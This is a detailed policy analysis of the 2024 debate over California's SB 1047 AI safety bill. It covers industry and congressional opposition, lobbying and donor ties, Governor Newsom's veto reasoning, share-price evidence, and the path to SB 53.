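Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. If states competed for the same few specialists, he said, every agency would have less expertise. Federal officials also negotiate with other countries and control exports and foreign investment, which affect whether companies should publish their models. He added that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that engineers would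 leave California. He thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the construction of data centres.

The point about expertise is a good one, because California's attorney general would have needed specialists to show that a company had not properly tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. But Kwon did not name a federal rule that could replace the bill. He cited the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden's executive order, and three bills in Congress. One bill backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers access to computing resources, and the third supported AI education. None of these, as he described them, would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Republican Party had also promised in July to repeal the executive order.

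Wiener's office replied the same day with *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), which said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety plans, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but only as examples of work he said should be left to the federal government. He did not call any of them badly drafted or ask for a change.

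Wiener's answer weakened the claim that OpenAI could not comply with the bill. It did not refute Kwon's argument that states should not regulate frontier models at all, which applied regardless of the bill's particular clauses. Wiener had made a stronger point in a letter ten days earlier, recalling that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing advanced models. Licensing would be a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047, but Altman had proposed it to the United States Senate, so his proposal did not contradict the company's preference for federal rules.

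Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered the company on 22 August with a letter supporting the bill. Kokotajlo had already told The Markup that he did not want to rely on voluntary promises because in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when money, power and reputation were at stake.

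Kokotajlo believed that SB 1047 would have prevented that release or led an employee to report it promptly, but this is doubtful. The model was far too small to fall under the bill's testing rules. The whistleblower rules covered smaller models, but mainly for reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which a limited trial of a 2022 model probably did not pose. The incident supports his distrust of voluntary rules better than it supports his claim about the bill.

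### The two Chambers of Commerce

Business associations had been asking for federal rules since the spring. On 8 May, a coalition told the Senate Appropriations Committee in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on 22 August that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. It was most concerned about small businesses, which it feared would lose access to free models. By its own count, nearly a third of small businesses in California already used AI to increase their profits.

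On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and 13 other associations asked Newsom for a veto. Several represented businesses that were more likely to use AI than to develop it, such as advertisers and land title companies. In their letter, the associations compared a model to an engine. They asked Newsom to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their product, and held them automatically liable if somebody did (CalChamber, 2024).

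This exaggerated a developer's liability, as Midha's comparison with carmakers did. The Chamber acknowledged that the final text required reasonable care, but questioned whether a developer that could not rule out a catastrophe could ever reasonably release a model. Ordinary negligence law allows people to take reasonable risks, so such a release can be reasonable, though no court had yet applied that law to a danger of this kind.

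The Chamber was wrong to say that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends large numbers of fraudulent messages. The bill counted a cyberattack only if it struck critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and very few phishing campaigns come close to that.

The Chamber's complaint about the thresholds was stronger, since they could burden a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. But a rule based on what a model can do would have applied to some of the small companies the Chamber wanted to protect.

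In the letter, the Chamber also quoted Newsom's warning at a May symposium about the danger of overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". It left out his next sentence, which The Markup reported as "At the same time we have an obligation to lead."

In August the Chamber told Assembly members that it wanted a national approach. By September it was proposing to Newsom that California act through an executive order or a bill the following year that might build on federal safety standards. Newsom could use that proposal to veto SB 1047 without seeming to oppose regulation.

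### Regulating development or misuse

Eight groups wrote jointly to Newsom on 27 August, the day before the Assembly voted. They included Chamber of Progress; NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies; and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the letter in full. The groups accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but said that no amendment could fix its main fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that punished people who misused AI.

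Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs an AI investment fund, told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks of a technology and that legislators should instead look at concrete risks from particular applications.

Midha and Ramaswamy had already made this objection for a16z, and the reply is again that punishing criminals does not make a developer test its model before release. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that technology companies were alarmed because the bill would hold them to the standards that apply to nearly every other product in America.

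The groups also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the same objection would apply to any law meant to prevent the first such disaster. They cited research that found language models could not acquire new skills on their own and therefore posed no existential threat. Even if the finding was correct, it did not address the bill's main concern, which was people using models to attack others.

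In their letter, NetChoice (2024) and its partners raised a more practical problem with the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The bill measured training costs at average market prices for cloud computing, but large customers negotiate discounts and special terms, so an average price is hard to determine. If one estimate put the cost of a training run at $90 million and another at $110 million, the developer couldn't tell whether the bill applied. This would have affected only companies near the threshold, since a run costing $300 million would clearly exceed it. The groups overstated the state's discretion, because the Government Operations Agency could change the limit on computing operations but not the cost threshold.

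They were right that CalCompute had shrunk to little more than a plan, and one that depended on a later budget.

### Democrats in Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Lofgren (2024) supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but asked the legislature to put the bill aside. She thought the science of AI safety was too immature for the bill's requirements. She also wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that developers would respond by no longer publishing open models.

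Wiener (2024) replied four days later that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. She had written that the bill was moving quickly, which puzzled him because he had published the outline almost a year before. He convincingly answered the charge of neglecting existing harms, explaining that Congress often combines proposals into one large bill, while California usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other bills, on subjects including deepfakes, election advertising and automated discrimination, and said about 30 AI bills were still pending in Sacramento. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too.

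Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, agreed "wholeheartedly" in a statement on 13 August that AI needed legislation, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. But he feared that this bill would be ineffective, punish developers and hold back innovation.

On 15 August eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him: Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that SB 1047 created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

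Members of Congress seldom comment on state bills. Lofgren told Wiener, the bill's author, that she rarely contacted the state legislature, and the eight members called their own letter "somewhat unusual". They were asking a governor of their own party to reject another Democrat's bill before the Assembly had voted on it. As far as The American Prospect could tell, Pelosi had never in her decades in Congress opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. KQED reported that Wiener would probably run for Pelosi's San Francisco seat when she retired, possibly against Pelosi's daughter Christine.

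Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, after the committee had amended the bill. They welcomed the new requirement for public reporting and called the author's changes "great improvements", but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. Lofgren had earlier warned that a "kill switch" would discourage entrepreneurs from building on other companies' models, but the letter to Rivas does not mention this.

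As another way to prevent attacks with biological and chemical weapons, they proposed controlling the physical tools an attacker needs. Such controls would help whether or not the attacker used AI, and they would not restrict software. But they would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, which doesn't require laboratory equipment. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a developer in another state could publish a dangerous model that Californians could download. This argument is weaker if courts would have applied the bill to developers outside California, as Wiener believed they would.

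Both women had defended California's privacy and clean air laws when others in Congress wanted to override them. They told Rivas that AI was different because it affected the whole country and would require international agreements.

Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that Congress could pass a law that overrode California's. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he suggested that members who disliked state rules should write federal ones. Congress had passed no national law on data privacy or on harms from social media. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks".

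On the day of the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom's decision and said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, then asked Pelosi and the other members who had requested the veto to pass national versions of the provisions they had said they supported. MacKenzie singled out whistleblower protections in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

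### Whether the bill relied on standards that did not exist

Lofgren's most specific claim was that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance "does not yet exist". The eight members repeated the claim to Newsom.

This objection fits the bill's early versions better than the later ones. The spring text required developers that lacked an exemption to follow "covered guidance", while the final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance. A company could then have departed from the guidance for a good reason, though its lawyers would probably have advised against it.

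The claim that the guidance did not exist was partly right. In July, NIST had published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, which Wiener acknowledged was not final. Gandhi did not mention that it was a draft, writing only that NIST had released guidance.

Opponents contradicted one another about NIST's draft. Meta and Lofgren said there were no standards to follow, while the California Chamber of Commerce cited the draft as proof that the federal government was acting and the state did not need to.

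These corrections do not refute the opponents' wider point that the science was immature. Wiener answered that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act, and Gandhi noted that leading developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Those developers could hardly call the tests impossible, though they could still doubt how a court would judge them.

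### How the arguments reached Congress

Supporters of the bill believed that members of Congress were repeating the industry's arguments. Gandhi told the eight members this directly, though he allowed that it might be unintentional. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* compares the letters opposing the bill and describes a chain in which a16z's claims passed to Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Pelosi.

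Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* pointed out that the 15 August congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's Fortune article. None of them mentioned that a16z had invested in Li's company, World Labs. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) described Li as California's top AI academic. It also linked to the congressional letter, so Pelosi plainly drew on her colleagues.

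The evidence that a16z influenced Li is much weaker. Its investment in her company gave it a chance to do so, but nobody has produced a message or draft showing that it gave her her arguments. Li had worked on AI for many years and could have reached her view of open-source software on her own.

Most of the arguments were also in circulation before a16z began its campaign in June, or came from other opponents:

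| Argument | Earlier use | Use by members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Washington should make the rules | Business coalition, 8 May | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August |
| There are no agreed safety tests | Meta, June | Lofgren, 7 August |
| Open-source AI would suffer | AI Alliance, May; a16z, June | Lofgren, 7 August |
| Companies would avoid California | a16z, 2 August | Lofgren, 7 August |

The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, says it first raised its concerns about open-source AI in May. The footnotes in Lofgren's first letter refer to a paper on open models by Stanford researchers, a federal report that advised against restricting such models for the time being, a Google article and a news story about Meta withholding a model from Europe. The letter doesn't cite a16z or Li. A16z's lawyer had used the Meta example five days earlier, and Lofgren may have taken it from him, but it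 was recent news that anyone following AI would have seen.

Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff regularly consulted academics, open-source developers, companies and venture capitalists. Members of Congress probably heard the same arguments from several sources at once, rather than through a single chain starting with a16z.

The industry could then repeat its arguments with more authority by citing Li and members of Congress. On 9 August CalChamber (2024) presented Li's article and Lofgren's letter together in its newsletter. OpenAI quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi, the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna, and NetChoice and its partners quoted the eight members. The governor could easily have counted one argument several times if he read all these letters.

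### Donations, shares and family

In The American Prospect, Lovely added up what three signers of the congressional letter, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, had received over their careers from their 20 largest contributors. Leading AI companies and investors, together with their employees, had given more than $2.7 million. Software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. The combined $4.2 million was nearly half of what the three had received from those top contributors. Google was the largest source, at almost $1 million. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

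Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million of shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her financial disclosure for 2023. In June and July 2024 her husband, Paul Pelosi, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares for about $2.4 million. He also sold 5,000 Microsoft shares in July for about $2.1 million.

These facts do not establish why anyone opposed the bill. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, where many of their constituents worked for the companies on the list, and the donations they received built up over careers that began well before SB 1047. Lovely's totals cover only three of the eight signatories. Lofgren had opposed other attempts to regulate large technology companies, which could reflect her convictions, her donors' wishes or her district's economy. The Pelosis' shares gave them a financial interest in the industry's success,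 but it is unclear how much a rule on safety testing would have affected the value of such large companies.

### Whether the bill served the largest companies

Some opponents had called SB 1047 an attempt by the big AI companies to write rules that would keep competitors out. Astral Codex Ten called it amusing that three of the biggest then opposed the bill. Their opposition is strong evidence that they had not arranged the bill for their own benefit. It is weaker evidence that the bill would not have helped them, because a company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

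Lofgren and Eshoo made the charge more carefully, arguing that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would try to influence the regulators to protect their position. This could have happened, because the Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for auditors, and the audited companies would have had a strong incentive to lobby it. But the two members also asked for ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements, which applied to a small firm only if it spent enough to cross the bill's thresholds.

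Meta gave its models away, and legal caution under the bill might have led it to stop, so its opposition is no surprise. OpenAI and Google, which sold access to their models, might have gained customers if Meta had stopped, but they also opposed the bill. They may have thought that the burden of audits, lawsuits and the precedent of a state law would outweigh that gain.

The venture capitalists who claimed to speak for small companies also had ties to large ones. The American Prospect noted that a16z and Y Combinator had both invested in OpenAI, and that a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. A letter of 8 August is better evidence that the bill worried open-source developers. It came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models; and Hugging Face, whose website hosts them. The three organizations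 supported the bill's goals and thanked Wiener's staff for listening, but asked him to change the text so that it would not harm their community (Mozilla, 2024).

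## Governor Newsom's veto and the explanations for it

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047. If he did neither, the bill would become law without his signature and take effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Regulating the Future* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

### What Newsom said before he decided

On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and was trying to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. He also said that California dominated the industry and that he didn't want to lose that.

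Newsom had also watched two leaders in the field argue about the bill backstage. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that one told him "absolutely" to sign it and the other "absolutely not". He told the conference that he felt responsible for addressing some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even its biggest promoters shared. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's eldest child, interviewed him on stage.

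Wiener held an online press conference that day with the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors, all urging Newsom to sign. Meta had been holding events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, an article on the National Organization for Women's website.

Three days later Newsom vetoed another AI bill, SB 892, which would have set standards for the automated decision systems that state agencies buy. No legislator had voted against it on the floor of either house (California Target Book, *SB 892*). SB 1047's large majorities therefore gave it little protection from a veto.

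Newsom voiced his doubts about the bill at Dreamforce, before most of the late appeals reached him. The Hollywood letter came a week later, and Y Combinator's chief executive wrote to him two days after that.

### Who had access to the governor

Newsom had known the leaders of the technology industry since his years as a San Francisco supervisor and mayor. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were guests at his wedding in 2008.

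According to Transformer, the lobbyist a16z hired was Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant. Lovely wrote that a16z had hired one of the governor's closest advisers. Both were arguing for the bill, but a news report, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), partly supports their accounts. It found that the bill's opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, though it did not identify which opponents hired which firms. None of the three accounts describes a conversation between Kinney and the governor about SB 1047.

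Y Combinator relied on Luther Lowe, its Washington-based head of public policy. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) describes his campaign but mentions no personal tie to Newsom. In July Lowe invited every AI founder in Wiener's district to an event at the company's headquarters. More than 100 people came, most of them to criticise the bill, and Lowe circulated a memo in Sacramento about the discussion.

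After the legislature passed the bill, Lowe urged Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, to ask Newsom for a veto. Tan did so on 26 September. "I like to think we had a big impact," Lowe said afterwards. Bloomberg noted that the veto message included several of the founders' concerns, such as the bill's lack of flexibility. But many other opponents had raised the same concerns, and Newsom had talked about a chilling effect nine days before Tan wrote.

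Newsom had more reason to listen to the investor Ron Conway, who had backed both him and Wiener. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Astral Codex Ten says he gave $200,000 and helped organise the industry against the recall. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral. Transformer wrote that he reportedly lobbied hard against the bill and seemed to threaten to ruin Wiener's career over it.

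Conway's donation and his opposition to the bill are well documented, but what he asked of Newsom is not. The account in Astral Codex Ten comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, and the blogger admitted he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much about the bill.

The evidence about the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman is even weaker. The blogger named him and Tan as influential opponents and guessed that "something vaguely similar" applied to them. Tan had asked for a veto in his letter, but Hoffman's praise for Newsom's leadership after the veto does not show that he lobbied for it.

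Newsom also had allies in Congress who wanted a veto. Pelosi was close to him, and a photograph in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) shows Lofgren sitting beside him at the Democratic convention in August, a few days after she wrote to him opposing the bill.

Supporters also had access to Newsom. One argued for the bill to him in person at Dreamforce, and several of the Hollywood signatories had given him money or campaigned for him. Unions were an important force in his party, but Lorena Gonzalez, who led the California Labor Federation, was frustrated with him. She told the Los Angeles Times that his favourite word was "innovation" and that he seemed to think even smart regulation hindered it.

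### What the lobbying filings show

California requires organisations that lobby the state to report each quarter what they spent and which bills they worked on. According to reports reproduced by California Target Book, IBM paid a lobbying firm $28,000 from July to September 2024 for work on three bills, and the firm named the governor's office specifically in connection with SB 1047. In the same quarter, Amazon paid another firm $34,500 for work on six bills, including SB 1047, and the California Chamber of Commerce paid a third firm $15,000 for work on five.

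Meta had started earlier, paying a firm $48,000 between January and March to lobby the legislature and the governor's office on two dozen bills, including SB 1047.

This collection includes only filings that also mention SB 892, so the absence of a16z and Y Combinator doesn't show that they didn't lobby on SB 1047. The reports also don't break down spending by bill. The Los Angeles Times gave a larger figure, finding that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of the year, but that total covers dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. The filings confirm that companies lobbied the governor's office on the bill, but they record only payments, not what anyone said.

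### Large models, small models and a false sense of security

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected the main argument of OpenAI and Lofgren, who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. He did not mention startups, open-source software or the shutdown rule, which had taken up much of the summer's dispute.

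Newsom's first objection was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology".

Supporters found this objection hard to take seriously. The bill excluded small models because opponents had demanded for months that it spare small developers, and Newsom had just warned of a chilling effect. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone wanted to reject the bill for regulating small models too little. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill.

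They were probably right about the politics, but CalChamber had already made the objection in its September letter. The objection was also an accurate description of the bill. If a laboratory had spent $5 million training a model on the genetic sequences of viruses, and the model had turned out to be good at making them more infectious, SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

The drafters could have dealt with that case by copying the lower threshold that President Biden's 2023 executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold.

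The worry about false security is weaker. A law that covers some dangerous models protects people better than no law, unless it keeps the state from covering the others, for instance because legislators decide they have dealt with AI and move on. Newsom offered no evidence that they would, and most voters had probably never heard of the bill, so it could hardly have made them complacent.

### Where a model is used

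Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

This is a misleading description of the bill's duties. If a bakery had used a chatbot built on a covered model to write advertisements, SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the bakery. It would have regulated the company that trained the model, and, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, it was concerned with whether the model was safe to release. But Newsom was right that the developer's duties would have been the same whether its customers used the model to write advertisements or to run a power station.

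One of the Astral Codex Ten blogger's sources suggested a generous interpretation, that Newsom wanted to regulate final applications. Under this approach, a company that adapted OpenAI's model for legal work, for example, would carry most of the responsibility for safety. The blogger replied that this would not address terrorism, because if al-Qaeda adapted Meta's model to plan an attack, California could not realistically expect it to comply with the state's rules on high-risk uses.

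This reply is convincing about deliberate misuse but less convincing about accidents. A model that acts with little human oversight can do far more damage running an electricity grid than running a bakery, and a rule for grid operators could prevent some catastrophes that a test before release might miss. The two approaches could have worked together, so the lack of rules on use was a reason to pass another bill and did not necessarily justify vetoing this one.

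A comment in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, an online discussion among effective altruists, suggests that Newsom thought the bill aimed at the wrong target and preferred laws against specific, known risks, like the deepfake bills he had signed. This explains his veto message better than the idea that he found the bill too weak. It fits his earlier remarks at Dreamforce about demonstrable and hypothetical risks. It also clarifies the message's passage about small models, which would then be an objection to using size as the test rather than a request for a lower threshold.

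### The demand for evidence

Newsom's last main objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing and to his administration's studies of how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

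In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the world's leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. He was appealing to the researchers' reputation rather than to data. His April argument to the Senate for the threshold of 10^26 operations would have been a better answer, because it was itself a simple trajectory analysis.

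The bill would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Developers would have had to keep test records and publish safety plans and audit reports, which would have given him more information about how quickly dangerous abilities were growing.

The strongest argument for Newsom's position is that the state should gather evidence before imposing duties on developers, since even Anthropic had thought it too early to set a standard for safety tests. Under a law that required only reporting, the state could have gathered that evidence without asking a court to decide what a careful developer should have done. But Newsom did not propose such a law in his veto message, and he wrote there that "safety protocols must be adopted", which SB 1047 would have required.

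Newsom's point about adaptability was weaker, because only the $100 million threshold was rigid. Companies could have updated their own tests, and the state could have changed the computing threshold.

### Wiener's complaint about the late advice

Wiener said he would have welcomed these criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the two houses, although he had met with a16z, several of the Stanford professors who opposed the bill, and the large technology companies.

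This account comes only from Wiener, but the silence he describes is more striking because Newsom's office sometimes negotiated over technology bills it disliked. That same weekend, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in self-driving trucks and wrote that he had offered several amendments, which the bill's backers had not accepted.

A governor may stay silent on a bill because giving advice creates an obligation to whoever follows it. If Wiener had made every change Newsom asked for, a veto would have been much harder to explain. Newsom had also warned about overregulation in May, but too generally to help anyone draft an amendment. An amendment could have fixed at least one of his objections, the gap for small biological models. Meeting his preference for regulating uses would have required replacing the bill.

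### The other AI bills and the expert group

Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, by KQED's count. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes some of the main ones, including AB 2013, which made developers publish information about their training data, and SB 942, which required hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. Others, such as the two bills on digital replicas of performers, dealt with deepfakes. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, cited this record when he said the governor rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry.

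None of these laws required a developer to check whether its model could help with a biological weapon. They show that Newsom was willing to regulate AI, and even its developers, but not that he had another solution to the problem SB 1047 addressed.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to design safeguards. The first member he named was Fei-Fei Li, who had interviewed him on stage earlier in the year and then publicly opposed the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called it ironic to ask outspoken opponents of the bill to do this work. Li answered in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that it would be ironic to leave out the people who were building AI, and that if startup founders had a conflict of interest, so did the large companies that had always had the most influence.

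Her reply doesn't remove her own conflict of interest, since both groups can have one. Olle's prediction that nothing meaningful would come of the group was too pessimistic, because the group's report the following year helped shape SB 53, which Newsom signed.

### Honest disagreement or political calculation

Few of the bill's supporters believed the veto message. Astral Codex Ten dismissed it as nonsense. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the real reasons were a mix of concern for the industry, lobbying and presidential ambition. He knew of only one person, Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's words at face value.

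There is more evidence that Newsom honestly disagreed with the bill than they allowed. He had favoured light regulation of technology for years. He published a book in 2013 that criticised governments for adopting technology too slowly, and he vetoed a bill on self-driving trucks in 2023 before vetoing a second one. His remarks at Dreamforce broadly match his veto message. His later signature on SB 53 also suggests that he objected to this bill rather than to every law on frontier models. However, he offered no changes while the bill was moving through the legislature, and he attacked it for exempting small models soon after worrying that it would discourage innovation.

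The argument that Newsom vetoed the bill for his donors depends more on Conway than on anyone else. Conway had helped save Newsom's job and wanted the bill to fail. But no document or witness shows that a donor's request changed the decision, and Newsom sometimes defied the industry. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of two trade groups that represented the largest technology companies. He had also signed a 2022 law on children's privacy and was angry when one of those groups, NetChoice, sued to block it. Donors and old friends may have influenced him more by shaping his view of the industry over 20 years than by asking for a favour in September.

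Of the explanations for the veto, fear of losing the industry is the one best supported by Newsom's own words. He said repeatedly that he wanted to keep California's dominance, and he opened the veto message with the number of AI companies in the state. He also had a budget to balance, and California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents. The technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped turn an enormous surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, called Newsom "quite risk-averse" and said he was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised opposition from the industry responsible for the biggest swings in that revenue.

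This motive overlaps with honest disagreement, because a governor who believes that a bill will drive companies away has a policy reason to veto it, even if he has heard the warning mostly from those companies.

Newsom's presidential ambition is the hardest explanation to test. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president within four to eight years. Newsom had that incentive, but he never confirmed that he acted on it. Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate when he vetoed the bill, so KQED presumed that his own plans were on hold. A future candidate would also have had reasons to sign the bill, since unions, actors and most polled voters supported it.

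Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested a simpler reason. Hardly anyone in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and many companies called it dangerous, so a veto may have seemed the safer choice. Newsom could sign a better bill the next year, but a company that had moved to Texas might not come back. Catastrophic risk was also hard to predict, but it gave companies no grounds for threatening to leave.

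Newsom most likely vetoed the bill because he feared it would hurt an industry he admired and depended on, could not judge the technical dispute himself, and heard the case against the bill from many people he trusted. Lobbying probably strengthened his opposition more than it created it. The arguments about small models look more like justifications for the veto than his motives for it.

### What share prices showed

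If SB 1047 had been about to devastate the AI industry, the veto should have raised the value of AI companies. Astral Codex Ten checked the share prices of two chipmakers, Nvidia and TSMC, and two software companies, Alphabet and Microsoft. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and on the next trading day the four stocks rose by an average of about 0.5 percent, as did the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies.

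An obvious reply is that investors expected a veto and had already allowed for it. But the day before, a prediction market, where people bet on future events, had given the bill about a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors agreed, share prices on Friday should have included a third of the damage they expected the bill to do. The veto removed that risk, so prices should have risen by the same amount:

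rise after the veto ≈ chance that he would sign × loss in value if he did

Dividing the rise by the probability investors had assigned to Newsom signing the bill gives the loss they expected from it. The four companies rose no more than the market as a whole, so the estimated loss is about zero. A cautious check is to treat the whole 0.5 percent as relief about the bill, in which case the estimate depends on that probability.

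| Chance that he would sign | Loss in value implied by a 0.5 percent rise |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |

None of these losses would be devastating. The blogger compared them with the 35 percent rise in Uber's shares when Californians voted to undo the state's rules on gig workers. Even a move a third that size, about 12 percent, would have been unmistakable. The comparison is a little unfair, because those rules threatened Uber's whole business, while SB 1047 concerned one activity of companies that also sold advertising, software and chips for other purposes.

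The method cannot detect smaller harm. If the bill would have cost a $3 trillion company $10 billion, a 33 percent chance of it becoming law would have lowered the share price by about 0.1 percent, far less than shares move on an ordinary day. Other news also made any effect harder to isolate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the lack of movement was strong evidence that the bill was harmless, mentioned possible damage that week to a supply of quartz that chipmakers needed. Some effects may also have cancelled out, because Google and Microsoft could have gained customers if the bill had discouraged rivals from giving their models away.

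Share prices are much weaker evidence about startups. The blogger argued that harm to startups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, and Nvidia rose by less than the Nasdaq. But startups were only some of Nvidia's customers, and those that adapted free models needed far fewer chips than the companies that trained those models. Hundreds of small firms could have lost a free model they relied on without visibly affecting Nvidia's share price.

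OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the developers most likely to fall under the bill, had no publicly traded shares in 2024. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI was a small part of what Microsoft's shareholders owned. Share prices also would not have shown the loss Newsom feared most. If a company moved its laboratory from San Francisco to Texas, California would lose the jobs and the income tax, but the company's shareholders might lose very little.

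## What advocates concluded and how they applied it to SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, but it does not require them to take reasonable care. Between the two bills, supporters and critics of SB 1047 argued about why it had failed, and SB 53 tested several of their conclusions.

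### The lessons people drew

The blogger Scott Alexander, who backed SB 1047, concluded that its supporters already had the public and the legislature on their side. He said about 65 percent of Californians supported them, which had partly surprised them. Wiener took comfort from the same polls. A year later, on the law podcast episode *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that support had been "pushing 80%", including in the poll that supporters and opponents wrote together. That poll found 62 percent, and the figures near 80 came from the sponsors' own surveys.

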